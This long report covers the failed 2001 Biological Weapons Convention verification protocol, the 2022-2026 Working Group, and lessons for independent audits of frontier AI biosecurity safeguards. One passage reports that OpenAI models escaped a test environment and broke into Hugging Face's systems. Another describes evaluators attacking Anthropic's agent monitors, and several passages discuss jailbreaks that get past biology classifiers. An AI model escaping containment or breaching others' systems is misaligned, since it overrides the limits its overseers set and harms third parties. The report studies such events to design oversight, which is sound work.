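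On the last day of the BWC's review conference in December 2001, the American delegation proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. No other country favoured this, and the conference was suspended for a year. Brugger's *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End* quotes a European official who called the late proposal "sabotage". An American official replied that disputes over non-compliance and technology transfers had already doomed the meeting, and that others had used the proposal as a pretext. The mandate has never formally ended, but the group has not met since August 2001.

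### Whether inspections would have caught anyone

Mahley's main argument was that almost any sizeable biological facility could contribute to a weapon, and he put the number of such facilities in the United States alone in the thousands, perhaps tens of thousands. Chemical inspectors, by contrast, can concentrate on a limited set of plants with recognisable equipment, and an undeclared plant of that kind is suspicious in itself. States would declare a nearly arbitrary selection of their biological facilities, and inspectors would visit a random sample of those, which Mahley called "twice-removed randomness". Most visits would also be to countries with large biotechnology industries, which he considered the least likely to cheat.

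Sweden had proposed 50 random visits a year, which would cover only declared sites. If states declared 1,000 sites in total, a figure chosen only for illustration, each would have a 5% chance of a visit in any year and about a 40% chance over ten years.

Supporters of the Protocol replied that random visits were never meant to find the hidden site. *Allergic Reaction*, which the biologist Barbara Hatch Rosenberg wrote shortly before the rejection, cites Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director for intelligence at the CIA. He argued that a government that wanted a secret weapons programme would ideally hide it in a commercial plant, which would explain its purchases of equipment and materials. If the plant had to be declared and might receive visitors, the government would move the work to a clandestine site, which is riskier to run and harder to supply. Intelligence agencies could then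 look for that site. Weak inspections could plausibly help in this way, but this depends on good intelligence, and neither side had evidence of how much inspections would deter a would-be violator.

Mahley had used similar reasoning himself. Rosenberg quotes his testimony to Congress in September 2000, in which he said the United States had never judged that the Protocol would make the treaty effectively verifiable. He said the government wanted more openness, which could "complicate the efforts of countries to cheat". Ten months later he faulted the draft for failing to improve verification. The government could reasonably have decided that openness was worth less than it had thought, but it already knew that the Protocol could not verify compliance.

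American negotiators had also asked for some of the text's weaknesses. According to Rosenberg, they were responsible for banning sampling during visits, giving the host control over access and replacing "accuracy" with "consistency". They secured exemptions for biodefence sites and opposed requiring declarations from production plants other than those making vaccines. American officials then complained that the text missed relevant facilities. Mahley's answer was that his government had studied the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not yield useful, accurate or complete information. If so, the concessions made no difference. But then no inspection agreement could have succeeded, and it is hard to explain why Washington had spent six years negotiating one.

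Inspectors could hardly have forced secrets out of a company, because the host state decided what they saw, and in his 2000 testimony Mahley had called the likely effect on American facilities "manageable". His stronger objection was that ordinary facts about a plant can reveal a good deal. Its total capacity may show how large a market its owner expects, and the layout of its equipment may show why it produces cheaply. A company would therefore have to conceal many innocent-looking things, which could start rumours that it had something to hide. A competitor or hostile government could exploit the rumours, and the company could refute them only by disclosing what it wanted to protect.

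Mahley saw no acceptable way to declare biodefence work. He argued that limited declarations would leave places for a violator to hide, while full ones would show an enemy what the United States could and could not defend against. His government had the largest biodefence programme that any participant had described, so it had the most to lose. This objection is more consistent with his earlier testimony than his others are.

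### What Russia and the developing countries wanted

Ward argues that the talks would have failed even without Mahley's speech. Besides its demands on definitions, Russia tried to restrict investigations. It first proposed that only the UN Security Council, where it has a veto, could authorise them. It later suggested a long review that would exclude evidence from defectors, who had exposed the Soviet programme. It also opposed any investigation of suspicious outbreaks of disease. When the American delegation cited the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk, Russian delegates repeated the old claim that tainted meat had caused them, years after Yeltsin had admitted the truth.

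The non-aligned countries wanted the Protocol to deliver aid and trade. Some proposed legally requiring richer members to help pay for laboratories and vaccine plants. In 1999 they proposed that technical assistance visits, which any facility could request, take priority over random inspections whenever requests exceeded the planned number. With enough requests in a given year, there would have been no random inspections.

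Export controls divided the delegations most. Iran, India, Pakistan and China led a campaign to abolish the Australia Group and require exporters to sell to any member that certified a peaceful use. Under their proposal, a state that was refused a sale could appeal to a panel of experts, whose majority decision would be binding. To defend its refusal, the exporter would have had to show that the buyer was breaking the treaty, and it would probably have had to hand over secret intelligence to do so. Western governments would have had to either expose their sources or supply a country they suspected.

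Rissanen's report from the time confirms much of this and describes transfers as arguably the most controversial subject of the negotiation. On the last day of the spring session, Tóth said that positions were still "very far apart". Tóth's text offered guidelines and optional consultations in place of a binding appeal. China found it one-sided and still demanded an end to discriminatory export controls, while Italy and the European Union objected that even optional consultations went too far.

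The same report gives less support to Ward's claim that failure was inevitable. He describes the spring session as an approaching "train wreck", but he had left the American delegation that February. Rissanen found a "generally positive feeling" when the session ended. Brazil, which had led the group's work on cooperation, thought the text offered politically workable solutions on technology transfers. Ward himself notes that the chairmen's compromise texts for the CWC and the nuclear test ban largely became the basis of the final treaties, even though China and radical non-aligned states challenged them and won further concessions. He believes the opposition to Tóth's text was broader and more intense. He may be right, but it was never tested. Rosenberg observes that American silence allowed China, Iran and the other objectors to hold out without having to decide whether they would reject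 an agreement.

### Who ended the talks

Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy in the Clinton White House, blamed the Bush administration. When Colin Powell, Bush's secretary of state, said the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion, Harris replied that it would have "embraced" the Protocol. Whitehair and Brugger cite an official in Geneva who said the United States was the only country at the July session that did not support the text.

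The timing supports Harris's account, since no other government had rejected the text outright and the negotiations stopped when the United States did. Her prediction about the Clinton administration is less well supported. She had sided with those in the government who wanted stronger inspections, and the departments that disagreed had not changed their position. Mahley had led the delegation under Clinton and then directed the Bush review that recommended rejection. Even a president who supported the agreement would have needed the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify it.

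The Bush administration ended the talks, and the mandate's consensus rule made this easy because it let one government stop the others from adopting an agreement. Tóth's text would have come into force after 65 ratifications spread across the world's regions, and it did not require any particular country to ratify. An inspection system could therefore legally have begun without the United States if the group had been able to adopt the text. Such a system might not have been worth much, however, since it would have left out the largest declared biodefence programme.

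### A second attempt

Governments did not put verification back on the BWC's formal agenda until 2022. The Biden administration had prepared for the change the year before, when *Statement by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on the U.S. Approach* (Sullivan, 2021) urged delegations to give up "all-or-nothing mindsets". The 2022 review conference created a Working Group to consider seven subjects, including compliance and verification, scientific advice, and international cooperation. The conference gave the group 60 working days over four years and encouraged it to finish by the end of 2025.

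The group missed that date. When its seventh session closed on December 12, 2025, delegates had reached page 21 of a 29-page draft and agreed on about half of the text, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025). The agreed share rose to about 75% in February 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). After the August session, it stood at 93.5%, including wording agreed only informally.

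The percentage overstates how close the group is to success. Every paragraph is provisional until all members accept the whole document, and in August some delegations refused to confirm wording they had accepted in informal talks. The remaining text also includes some of the hardest questions. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the chairman had to set aside disputes over consensus, the powers of the annual meeting and economic sanctions so that delegates could discuss anything else. Iran and Russia have raised the most persistent objections to the overall package.

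On verification, the draft would only set up another group to discuss the subject after the next review conference, in 2027. Delegates disagree even about the terms of that discussion. Some insist that verification measures must be legally binding, while others would also consider voluntary ones. In February the United States proposed limiting verification to Articles I and II of the treaty, which ban the weapons and require states to destroy any they have. Other delegations want it to cover the whole treaty, including Article X, which promises technical exchange. Much the same bargain divided the Ad Hoc Group.

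American policy has also changed with the administration. Guthrie reports that the United States supported a set of Chinese-backed biosecurity guidelines for scientists in 2022 but by December 2025 could no longer accept a paragraph endorsing them. The Working Group's final session runs from December 7 to 11, 2026. The Italian diplomat Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process "risks imploding" if it ends without agreement.

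### An offer of AI verification

On September 23, 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead a campaign to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention and pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement was unexpected because the US government had opposed verification mechanisms for most of the previous 25 years. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, advised treaty members to spend less time analysing the details and more time using the political opportunity.

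The United States gave few details. The passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and the White House published no plan, as The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* points out. The United States submitted no working paper to the December session in Geneva, but held a lunchtime event instead. The event's flyer on UNODA's website, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as the first topic.

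At the event Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments compile their yearly declarations, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification in his closing paragraph but didn't connect it to AI. The speakers avoided an audience question about how anyone would establish that an AI verification system worked.

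Some of these uses are sensible. The VEREX experts valued comparisons between a state's declarations and outside information, and software that reads publications and trade records in many languages could make those comparisons much less work. But Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that such a system cannot create a verification regime that members have not agreed to. Better analysis of declarations would produce more grounds for suspicion, but somebody would still have to decide whether inspectors could visit a suspected site, and the 2001 talks ended before governments had settled that.

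### Causes that could recur in AI audits

A developer that negotiates the terms of its own audit could repeat the sequence Rosenberg describes. The developer asks the auditor not to test certain systems, not to keep samples of the logs and not to mention refused requests in the report. Each restriction may have a good reason, but the developer or a critic of auditing can then point out that the audit proves very little. Auditors can reduce this risk by recording each restriction next to the claim it weakens, and by disclosing that a request was refused even when they cannot disclose what they asked for. Tóth's text would have forbidden inspectors to disclose refusals.

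The standard of success could also change, as it did between Mahley's testimony in 2000 and his speech in 2001. An audit meant to catch careless mistakes will look worthless to someone who expects it to uncover deliberate fraud. Stating the intended level of assurance in advance makes it harder for either side to change the standard later, but a company's new management could still decide that the audit is no longer worth the trouble.

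Divisions inside a company could cause delays like those in Washington. A safety team might welcome an auditor while the lawyers, security staff and product managers want to keep the auditor out. An auditor who deals only with the safety team may mistake that team's enthusiasm for the company's consent. Voting rules also matter, because if developers write a common auditing standard by consensus, the most reluctant of them can set its limits. If an auditor needs the company's approval for every additional test, the audit is under a green-light rule in which only the company can vote.

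Other causes were specific to treaties between rival states. States suspected of having biological weapons helped write the rules for investigating them, and every state had to accept the same inspections it wanted to impose on others. An AI auditor does not have to open its own laboratories to the developer in return. A national legislature can require an audit by majority vote, without the consent of the companies or of a foreign government. Some states also wanted vaccine plants or an end to export controls in return for accepting inspections, which AI developers do not ordinarily request.

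Mahley's argument about the number of sites is also much weaker for AI. Only a few companies build frontier models, so an auditor could examine all of them every year instead of sampling from tens of thousands of sites. Auditing becomes difficult again once a company publishes a model's weights or a thief copies them, because copies can then run where the auditor can't see them. The political obstacles would also return if governments tried to verify one another's AI systems under a treaty, because the states with the most to hide would again have a say in what inspectors could see.

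## Deciding who audits, when, and by what right

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require large AI developers to hire an outside auditor, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The legislature passed the law, SB 315, by majority vote. The requirement takes effect in 2028, and until then outsiders in the United States can examine biosecurity safeguards only with the developer's permission.

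### Access by invitation

Outsiders who get non-public access to frontier models mostly work under private contracts. Brundage and colleagues describe these as one-off agreements whose terms are rarely public and which leave the developer a lot of influence over timing, scope and publication. An auditor can enforce a contract, unlike a public promise, but it covers only what the developer agreed to, and the developer can decline to sign another.

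Some developers have recently let evaluators work inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early cases. In March 2026 one employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

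The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised more of these arrangements, but neither case dealt with biology. Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with the risks that arise when developers use AI internally and adding other subjects later. Evaluators could therefore have desks at Anthropic for a year without examining Fable's biology classifier.

Six companies made a broader promise on September 29, 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord provides for internal controls, internal and external audits, and oversight by company boards. It is voluntary, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

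A government institute could bring expertise and classified knowledge of biological threats that private auditors lack. In the United States this would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to make a CAISI evaluation compulsory before each release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not have blocked a release, and a developer could have gone ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline, so models could have been released without a full evaluation if the institute was understaffed. The same analysis suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

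### What the laws require

| Law or code | Outside check required | Reach over biosecurity safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | None | Developers publish a safety framework and have to follow it |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 1, 2027 | None | Much the same as California's |
| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from January 1, 2028 | Yearly independent audit | The auditor checks whether the developer follows its framework, including any biology safeguards it describes |
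| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for companies that sign it | Evaluations by independent outsiders | The evaluators test the model, and biological weapons are among the risks covered |

The three state laws are very similar apart from the Illinois audit, according to DLA Piper (2026). Each requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, to follow it, and to send the state their risk assessments and reports of critical safety incidents. California allows 15 days for an incident report and New York 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Under either law, a developer that ignored its own biology safeguards would be breaking the law. But no outsider has to check, and the state would probably learn of the breach only from the company, a journalist or an employee. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI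 Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's law doesn't protect whistleblowers.

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies its audit to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The computing threshold doesn't measure a model's abilities, so a developer that found a more efficient way to train could stay below it while building a model with the same biological skills.

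The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One way a model could do so, according to the act, is by giving "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a biological weapon. The definition excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion could matter a great deal in biology, where a model may help most by finding scattered public facts, putting them in order and explaining why an experiment failed. A developer could argue that the exclusion covers such help because each fact was already in a journal.

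The auditor must determine whether the developer has complied with the act's rules on frameworks and reports, and assess its internal controls in detail. The framework has to describe how the developer sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards and uses outsiders to test them, but the act does not specify how strong a safeguard must be. An auditor can check a commitment to screen every public route to the model with a classifier, whereas almost any classifier would satisfy a commitment to "appropriate mitigations". Precise commitments therefore give the auditor more to find fault with, and a developer's lawyers may well advise against making them.

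Charnock and colleagues note that in Europe, companies that sign the code of practice must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. This requirement comes closer to testing whether a safeguard works, but it does not oblige the evaluators to check whether the company keeps its other promises.

Congress could still block the Illinois audit before it begins. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If Congress passed such a law in 2027 and it covered SB 315, the first audits might not take place until 2030.

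### Amodei's proposals and the charge of protecting incumbents

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a federal law that goes beyond the state ones. In June 2026 he compared frontier models to aircraft and argued for mandatory technical testing similar to the Federal Aviation Administration's. The risks he wanted models tested for included biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

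*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

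Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that each frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the company's own evaluations and risk reports. This task is broader than the Illinois auditor's main one, because the evaluator could criticise a badly designed biology test even if the company had followed its framework exactly.

Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase means that an industry has bent regulation to its own benefit. Here, the charge is that rules a rich company can easily afford will keep smaller rivals out.

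Amodei answers that the state laws exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Lawfare reports that startups dispute whether these exemptions spare them the burden of compliance. They may be right, since a large customer could demand the same audit from a small supplier that the law requires of a big one. The Illinois act also requires frameworks to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and the biggest companies are likely to dominate that consensus.

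The cost of the audit is weak evidence for the charge, because a level 2 audit would cost about $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The charge is stronger against a power to block training, because a company with experienced lawyers and good contacts in government would probably get permission sooner. But Amodei's waiting period would slow the leading developers most, including Anthropic. Congress could adopt the audits without the other measures.

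Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have called for legislation, but the White House may resist, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

### What should start an audit

Illinois chose a yearly audit, which everyone can plan for and which doesn't require anyone to accuse the company of anything. European governments made a similar case for random visits in the Ad Hoc Group. According to Tucker, they argued that inspections based on accusations would be rare, expensive and politically difficult to start, and that inspectors needed regular work in between. But a fixed schedule lets a company prepare for the audit. The schedule also isn't tied to risk, so a model released in February, just after a January audit, would go unaudited for almost a year.

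Audits tied to new models happen when abilities are most likely to have changed. Auditing before release also gives the developer a strong reason to cooperate quickly. But someone has to decide what counts as new. The Illinois act requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model and lets each developer explain in its framework how it decides which models qualify. When Anthropic loosened Fable's biology classifier, it could have argued that it had not modified the frontier model at all.

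Auditing after an incident lets auditors examine a failure that really happened, but in biology this can be far too late. Under the Illinois act, the kind of critical safety incident most relevant to a biology safeguard is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A jailbreak that defeats the classifier would not count until someone had used it to hurt people, and even then the act does not require a new audit. A better trigger would be the discovery of a repeatable way past the safeguard, whether or not anyone had misused it. It would also help if developers and evaluators agreed on access in advance, because negotiating it during an emergency takes days in which an attack may still work.

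Accusations are the most contentious trigger. In the treaty talks, Britain and others wanted the inspectors' own organisation to be able to request a clarification visit. Opponents said an organisation that both raised and investigated suspicions would lose its neutrality. Non-aligned countries proposed that a state asking for an investigation of a disease outbreak should first supply evidence that the outbreak was not natural. Some Western delegations objected that the investigation was meant to find this out. American drug companies wanted probable cause and a three-quarters vote before any inspection, because they feared harassment by hostile states.

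An AI developer could reasonably fear the same from its competitors. But an accuser can often prove the accusation without entering the company. A researcher who has found a way to bypass the biology classifier can show it privately to an auditor, who then repeats it on an ordinary account. A rule that opened an audit after a successful demonstration would block most frivolous complaints without requiring outsiders to provide evidence that only the developer holds. It would not help an employee who suspects that the company has quietly exempted a large customer from the classifier. That kind of accusation needs a green-light decision by someone outside the company.

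Brundage and colleagues recommend thorough periodic audits of governance and other things that change slowly, extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents, and continuous automated checks of the public service. This combination seems right for biology safeguards, which can change overnight while the team that runs them stays the same.

### From fifty random visits to five companies

Sweden's plan called for 50 random visits a year. Assuming 1,000 declared sites, each site would have had a 5% chance of a visit in any given year, so a state that misused a declared plant for only two years would have faced about a 10% chance of a visit there.

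These are averages, and Sweden proposed giving each of five regional blocs ten visits. If the Western bloc had 600 of the 1,000 sites and another bloc had 50, a Western site would have a 1.7% chance of a visit each year, while a site in the small bloc would have a 20% chance. Non-aligned countries called equal quotas discriminatory and wanted visits in proportion to the number of declared sites. That would have given every site a 5% chance and sent 30 of the 50 visits to the West.

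There are only about five frontier developers, so an auditor can visit all of them every year, and only the timing of each visit is uncertain. Timing matters because configurations change during the year. Fable alone had at least three in 2026: the original with its broad biology classifier, the version with the loosened classifier, and Fable 5.2. If a developer changed its model, classifier or blocking threshold every two weeks, it would run 26 configurations a year. An annual audit that tested one of them would cover about 4%, no better than the Swedish plan's coverage of sites.

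Auditors can test AI safeguards often and at low cost because they can work remotely. If a safeguard stops working for 30 days and an auditor sends test requests on six randomly chosen days of the year, the chance that at least one test falls within the gap is about 40%. Testing on 12 random days raises the chance to 64%, and weekly testing makes it certain. The auditor has to use accounts that the developer cannot recognise. These tests cover only the routes open to ordinary customers, so auditors would still need to examine the company's records to check special versions for large clients.

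### Payment, scope and publication

Under the Illinois act, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. These rules prevent crude bribery, but an auditor can still go easy on a client in the hope of being hired again next year, and a developer that dislikes one report can look for a more lenient firm.

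Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard terms that prevent such shopping. They also propose a body that would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, like the one that oversees the accountants of American public companies. A more direct remedy would be to have the state choose the auditor and charge the developer. Illinois already makes large developers share the cost of administering the act, so it would have a way to collect the money.

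Letting the audited party choose its auditors gives it more control than drug companies asked for in the treaty talks, where they wanted inspectors "acceptable to the inspected state-party". The CWC offers a workable compromise. A state can reject a proposed inspector when the inspection organisation circulates its list of names, but cannot remove someone from a team after receiving notice of the team's arrival. An AI developer could likewise object in advance to an auditor who had just left a competitor, but not veto an auditor who was about to test its classifier.

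The Illinois act sets the scope of the audit and entitles the auditor to all materials "reasonably necessary" for it, including unredacted versions of published documents. The act has no procedure for settling disputes about what is necessary. The audit report must describe the information the auditor reviewed, but need not list what the auditor requested but did not receive. For embedded evaluators, Charnock and colleagues propose that the developer grant any request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and share that reason with the evaluator.

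The developer also controls publication. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it publishes a summary and a copy of the report, from which it may remove trade secrets and material that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It has to describe and justify what it removes, as far as those concerns allow. The state agency and the attorney general also get the redacted version. Some redaction is unavoidable in biology, since a full report might explain how to get a dangerous answer. But a company that edits criticism of itself will be tempted to remove embarrassing passages by calling them hazardous. Charnock and colleagues would leave editorial control with the evaluators, who would state whether any removal affected their conclusions.

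### The UN inspectors in Iraq and national intelligence

An auditor can be independent of the company and still serve someone else. The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to disarm Iraq, but gave it few resources of its own. Governments lent it experts and kept paying them, and the United States supplied intelligence and U-2 spy flights. Since Iraq was concealing its weapons work, the inspectors had good reason to accept this help. They also began to intercept the communications of Iraqi security units they suspected of moving hidden material. Some of those units also protected Saddam Hussein, so the intercepts were valuable to governments that wanted to remove him.

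In January 1999 the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's inspections in Iraq to gather intelligence for its own purposes. The *Post* added in March that American agencies had placed agents and eavesdropping equipment with the inspection teams without the UN's knowledge. Richard Butler, who headed UNSCOM, denied that it had spied for Washington. Iraq had made the accusation for years, often to obstruct legitimate searches, and the reports made it much harder to dismiss.

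In December 1999, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission that employed its staff as UN officials instead of borrowing them from governments. Its chairman, Hans Blix, still accepted intelligence from national agencies but insisted that the commission give them none in return.

A government institute that audits AI developers would need a similar rule. Its biologists may need secret information about real weapons programmes to write good tests. The developer's logs contain questions from scientists around the world, and intelligence services would want a list of working jailbreaks. If customers believed that auditors passed such material on, developers would have a defensible reason to keep the auditors out. The institute could accept intelligence to design its tests but share only its findings about the safeguard outside the audit.

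### After a failed audit

In Illinois, a report that a developer has ignored its own biology safeguards carries no automatic penalty. Only the attorney general can sue under the act, for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The same limits apply to a developer that never commissions the audit, so a first offence could cost it no more than a level 2 audit would. The act doesn't let any official withdraw a model because of an auditor's findings.

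Bad publicity may hurt a company more than the fine, but it works slowly, and a broken classifier is dangerous as soon as someone finds a way past it. Charnock and colleagues recommend making a senior employee accountable for the evaluators' findings, taking serious or unresolved problems to the board, and eventually involving a government body if the company fails to act. The developer would also publish which recommendations it intends to adopt. For a biology safeguard, the auditor would first have to warn the developer privately on the day of the discovery. The developer could then restrict the affected route until the same auditor had tested the repair, and the public report could follow without the method of attack.

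Someone needs the authority to order that restriction if the company refuses. Amodei would give the government power to block risky training, but a failed biology audit calls for a narrower power to suspend the model, or only its answers on dangerous biology, until it passes a new test.

Severe consequences can also end inspections. In December 1998 Butler reported that Iraq was not cooperating fully, and American and British aircraft began bombing the next day. The inspectors had already left, and Iraq did not let UN weapons inspectors return until November 2002. A developer that admits auditors voluntarily can likewise stop inviting them if a bad report might prevent a product launch. If a statute required the audits, the developer would have to let them back in.

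## Collecting declarations and checking them

An auditor with the right to enter a company still needs to know what is there, so inspectors usually start from a declaration, in which the inspected party describes its sites and activities for others to check against what is there. The BWC's members have exchanged such declarations every year since 1987 but have never appointed anyone to check them. Frontier developers publish documents about their safeguards in much the same way.

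### What governments report

The treaty's members agreed on these reports, called confidence-building measures (CBMs), at their review conference in 1986. The stated aim was to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" and to improve cooperation in peaceful biology. Experts designed the first forms the following year. They covered four areas, which the 1991 review conference expanded to eight, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The 2011 conference dropped a form on contacts between scientists and made small changes to others. Six forms remain:

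- **Form A** covers research laboratories and national biodefence programmes. For each biodefence site, a government gives such details as its location, laboratory space, staff numbers, funding and the types of organism studied.
- **Form B** is for outbreaks of infectious disease and similar events caused by toxins.
- **Form C** is about publishing the results of biological research.
- **Form E** lists laws, regulations and other national measures.
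- **Form F** covers past offensive and defensive weapons research, going back to 1946.
- **Form G** lists vaccine production plants.

A cover sheet lets governments tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" for each form. This saves a small country a lot of work, but the tick may be all that other members learn about that form's subject.

The treaty does not mention CBMs. The 1986 conference described them as "politically binding", and governments still disagree about what that means. Some consider themselves obliged to file because they agreed to the measures by consensus, while others treat filing as voluntary. A state that files nothing has not broken the treaty, whereas the Ad Hoc Group's Protocol would have made declarations a legal duty.

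### How many governments take part

In 2021, more than half of the members submitted returns for the first time. The total first passed 100 in 2023, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), and reached a record in 2024. The 2025 figure is the Implementation Support Unit's count about five months after the April 15 deadline. At that point, the unit expected the final total to beat the record.

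| Year of filing | Returns | Members | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 106 | 185 | 57% |
| 2024 | 113 | 187 | 60% |
| 2025, to September 12 | 108 | 189 | 57% |

The Implementation Support Unit is an office in Geneva with a planned staff of four, funded by the treaty's members and housed by the UN. *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (United Nations, 2025) records the filing figures that the unit's chief, Daniel Feakes, gave delegates in August 2025. The number of members that had never filed a return had fallen from 62 in 2020 to 35, and 63 members had filed in each of the past six years. Only 67 met the 2025 deadline, though that was up from 39 in 2020.

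Feakes attributed much of the increase to outreach. Since 2022 his unit had run 55 training events for 1,888 people from 145 member states. Donations paid for most of this work, and he warned that the progress could reverse if they stopped.

The number of returns does not measure their quality. A government can start by submitting only the forms for which it has information and add the rest in later years, an approach that Japan has promoted. The unit's reports on CBMs are purely statistical, as the Swiss delegation complained at the same meeting, so the official figures do not show what share of returns are incomplete or wrong.

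Some of the gaps are probably unintentional. Many of the officials who compile the returns have no legal power to demand information from other ministries, let alone from private laboratories. The unit surveyed about 60 such officials at a workshop in 2024. About 42% had been doing the job for only one or two years, and about half said they needed guidance or significant help. So when a laboratory is missing from a return, the government may be hiding it, or the official responsible may never have heard of it.

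### Who reads the returns

Each government decides whether to publish its return or restrict it to other members. In August 2025, 65% of that year's returns were restricted. Outside researchers could read the other 35%, which came from about 36 of the treaty's 189 members.

Governments can read all of each other's returns, but few do so regularly. At the 2024 workshop, 29% of the officials surveyed said they never looked at other countries' returns, 30% said they hardly ever did, 34% said they sometimes did, and 7%, or about four people, said they did regularly. The survey was not representative, and intelligence analysts who study the returns would not normally attend a workshop on filling them in. But the unit's website had registered users from only 126 member states, so a third of member states had nobody who could log in to read the restricted returns there.

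Members could make the returns more useful by having someone summarise them. In the survey, 77% of officials saw value in discussing returns collectively. A draft before the Working Group in 2025 would have asked the unit to compile factual information from the returns. Iran objected to any use of open sources in this work. Excluding open sources would rule out the comparisons with outside information that the VEREX experts had valued.

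### What 53 experts thought of the system

The most detailed study of how participants see CBMs is *BWC confidence-building measures* (2024), by Shearer, Potter and colleagues. Between May 2023 and January 2024, they held 37 interviews with 53 people in 24 countries. Thirty-eight of the interviewees worked on or with national delegations, and the other 15 took part as independent experts. The researchers let interviewees steer the conversation and promised not to attribute their remarks. They then labelled interview passages using a set of 73 themes and examined which themes came up most often, which occurred together, and where delegates and independent experts differed in emphasis.

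The researchers invited more than 160 people and offices in 87 countries. Those who accepted probably care more about CBMs than those who did not, so the study is better evidence of why the system disappoints its supporters than of what governments in general think.

Interviewees generally agreed that the returns help to build confidence. But they said that governments doubt the returns are accurate and seldom analyse them, so they see little reason to spend weeks preparing their own. Each missing return makes the whole collection less informative, which gives governments even less reason to submit. The first return takes by far the most work, because officials have to find out which laboratories and ministries hold the information. In later years they can update the previous version.

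Many delegates valued preparing their country's return because it showed them who was doing biological research there, which laws had changed and where regulation had gaps. A government gets these benefits even if nobody else reads its return. Poorer countries also valued the returns as a way to find partners and sources of aid, which works only if other governments read the returns.

Some interviewees proposed making CBMs legally binding to increase participation. Several others would accept this only as part of a wider agreement that included verification. *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (CBW Events, 2025) reports that the same proposal attracted support at the August 2025 session in Geneva, as did calls to publish more returns. A legal duty would probably bring in more returns, but if nobody checked them, it could also bring in more careless ones.

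Asking for more detail involves a similar trade-off. Longer forms would give readers more information but might discourage the governments that already struggle to complete them. Delegates from smaller states, led by Bhutan, argued that the main obstacle was a lack of resources, not of political will. Shearer and colleagues' interviews partly support this. The people interviewed described two main barriers, the effort required and the dispute over whether anyone had to file at all.

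### South Africa's account of its past

South Africa ratified the BWC in 1975. In 1981 its military began Project Coast, a secret chemical and biological programme under an army doctor, Wouter Basson. Much of the biological work took place at Roodeplaat Research Laboratories, a front company near Pretoria that also did ordinary commercial research. The government wound the programme down in the early 1990s, as apartheid was ending. In its CBM return it described past defensive work but no offensive programme.

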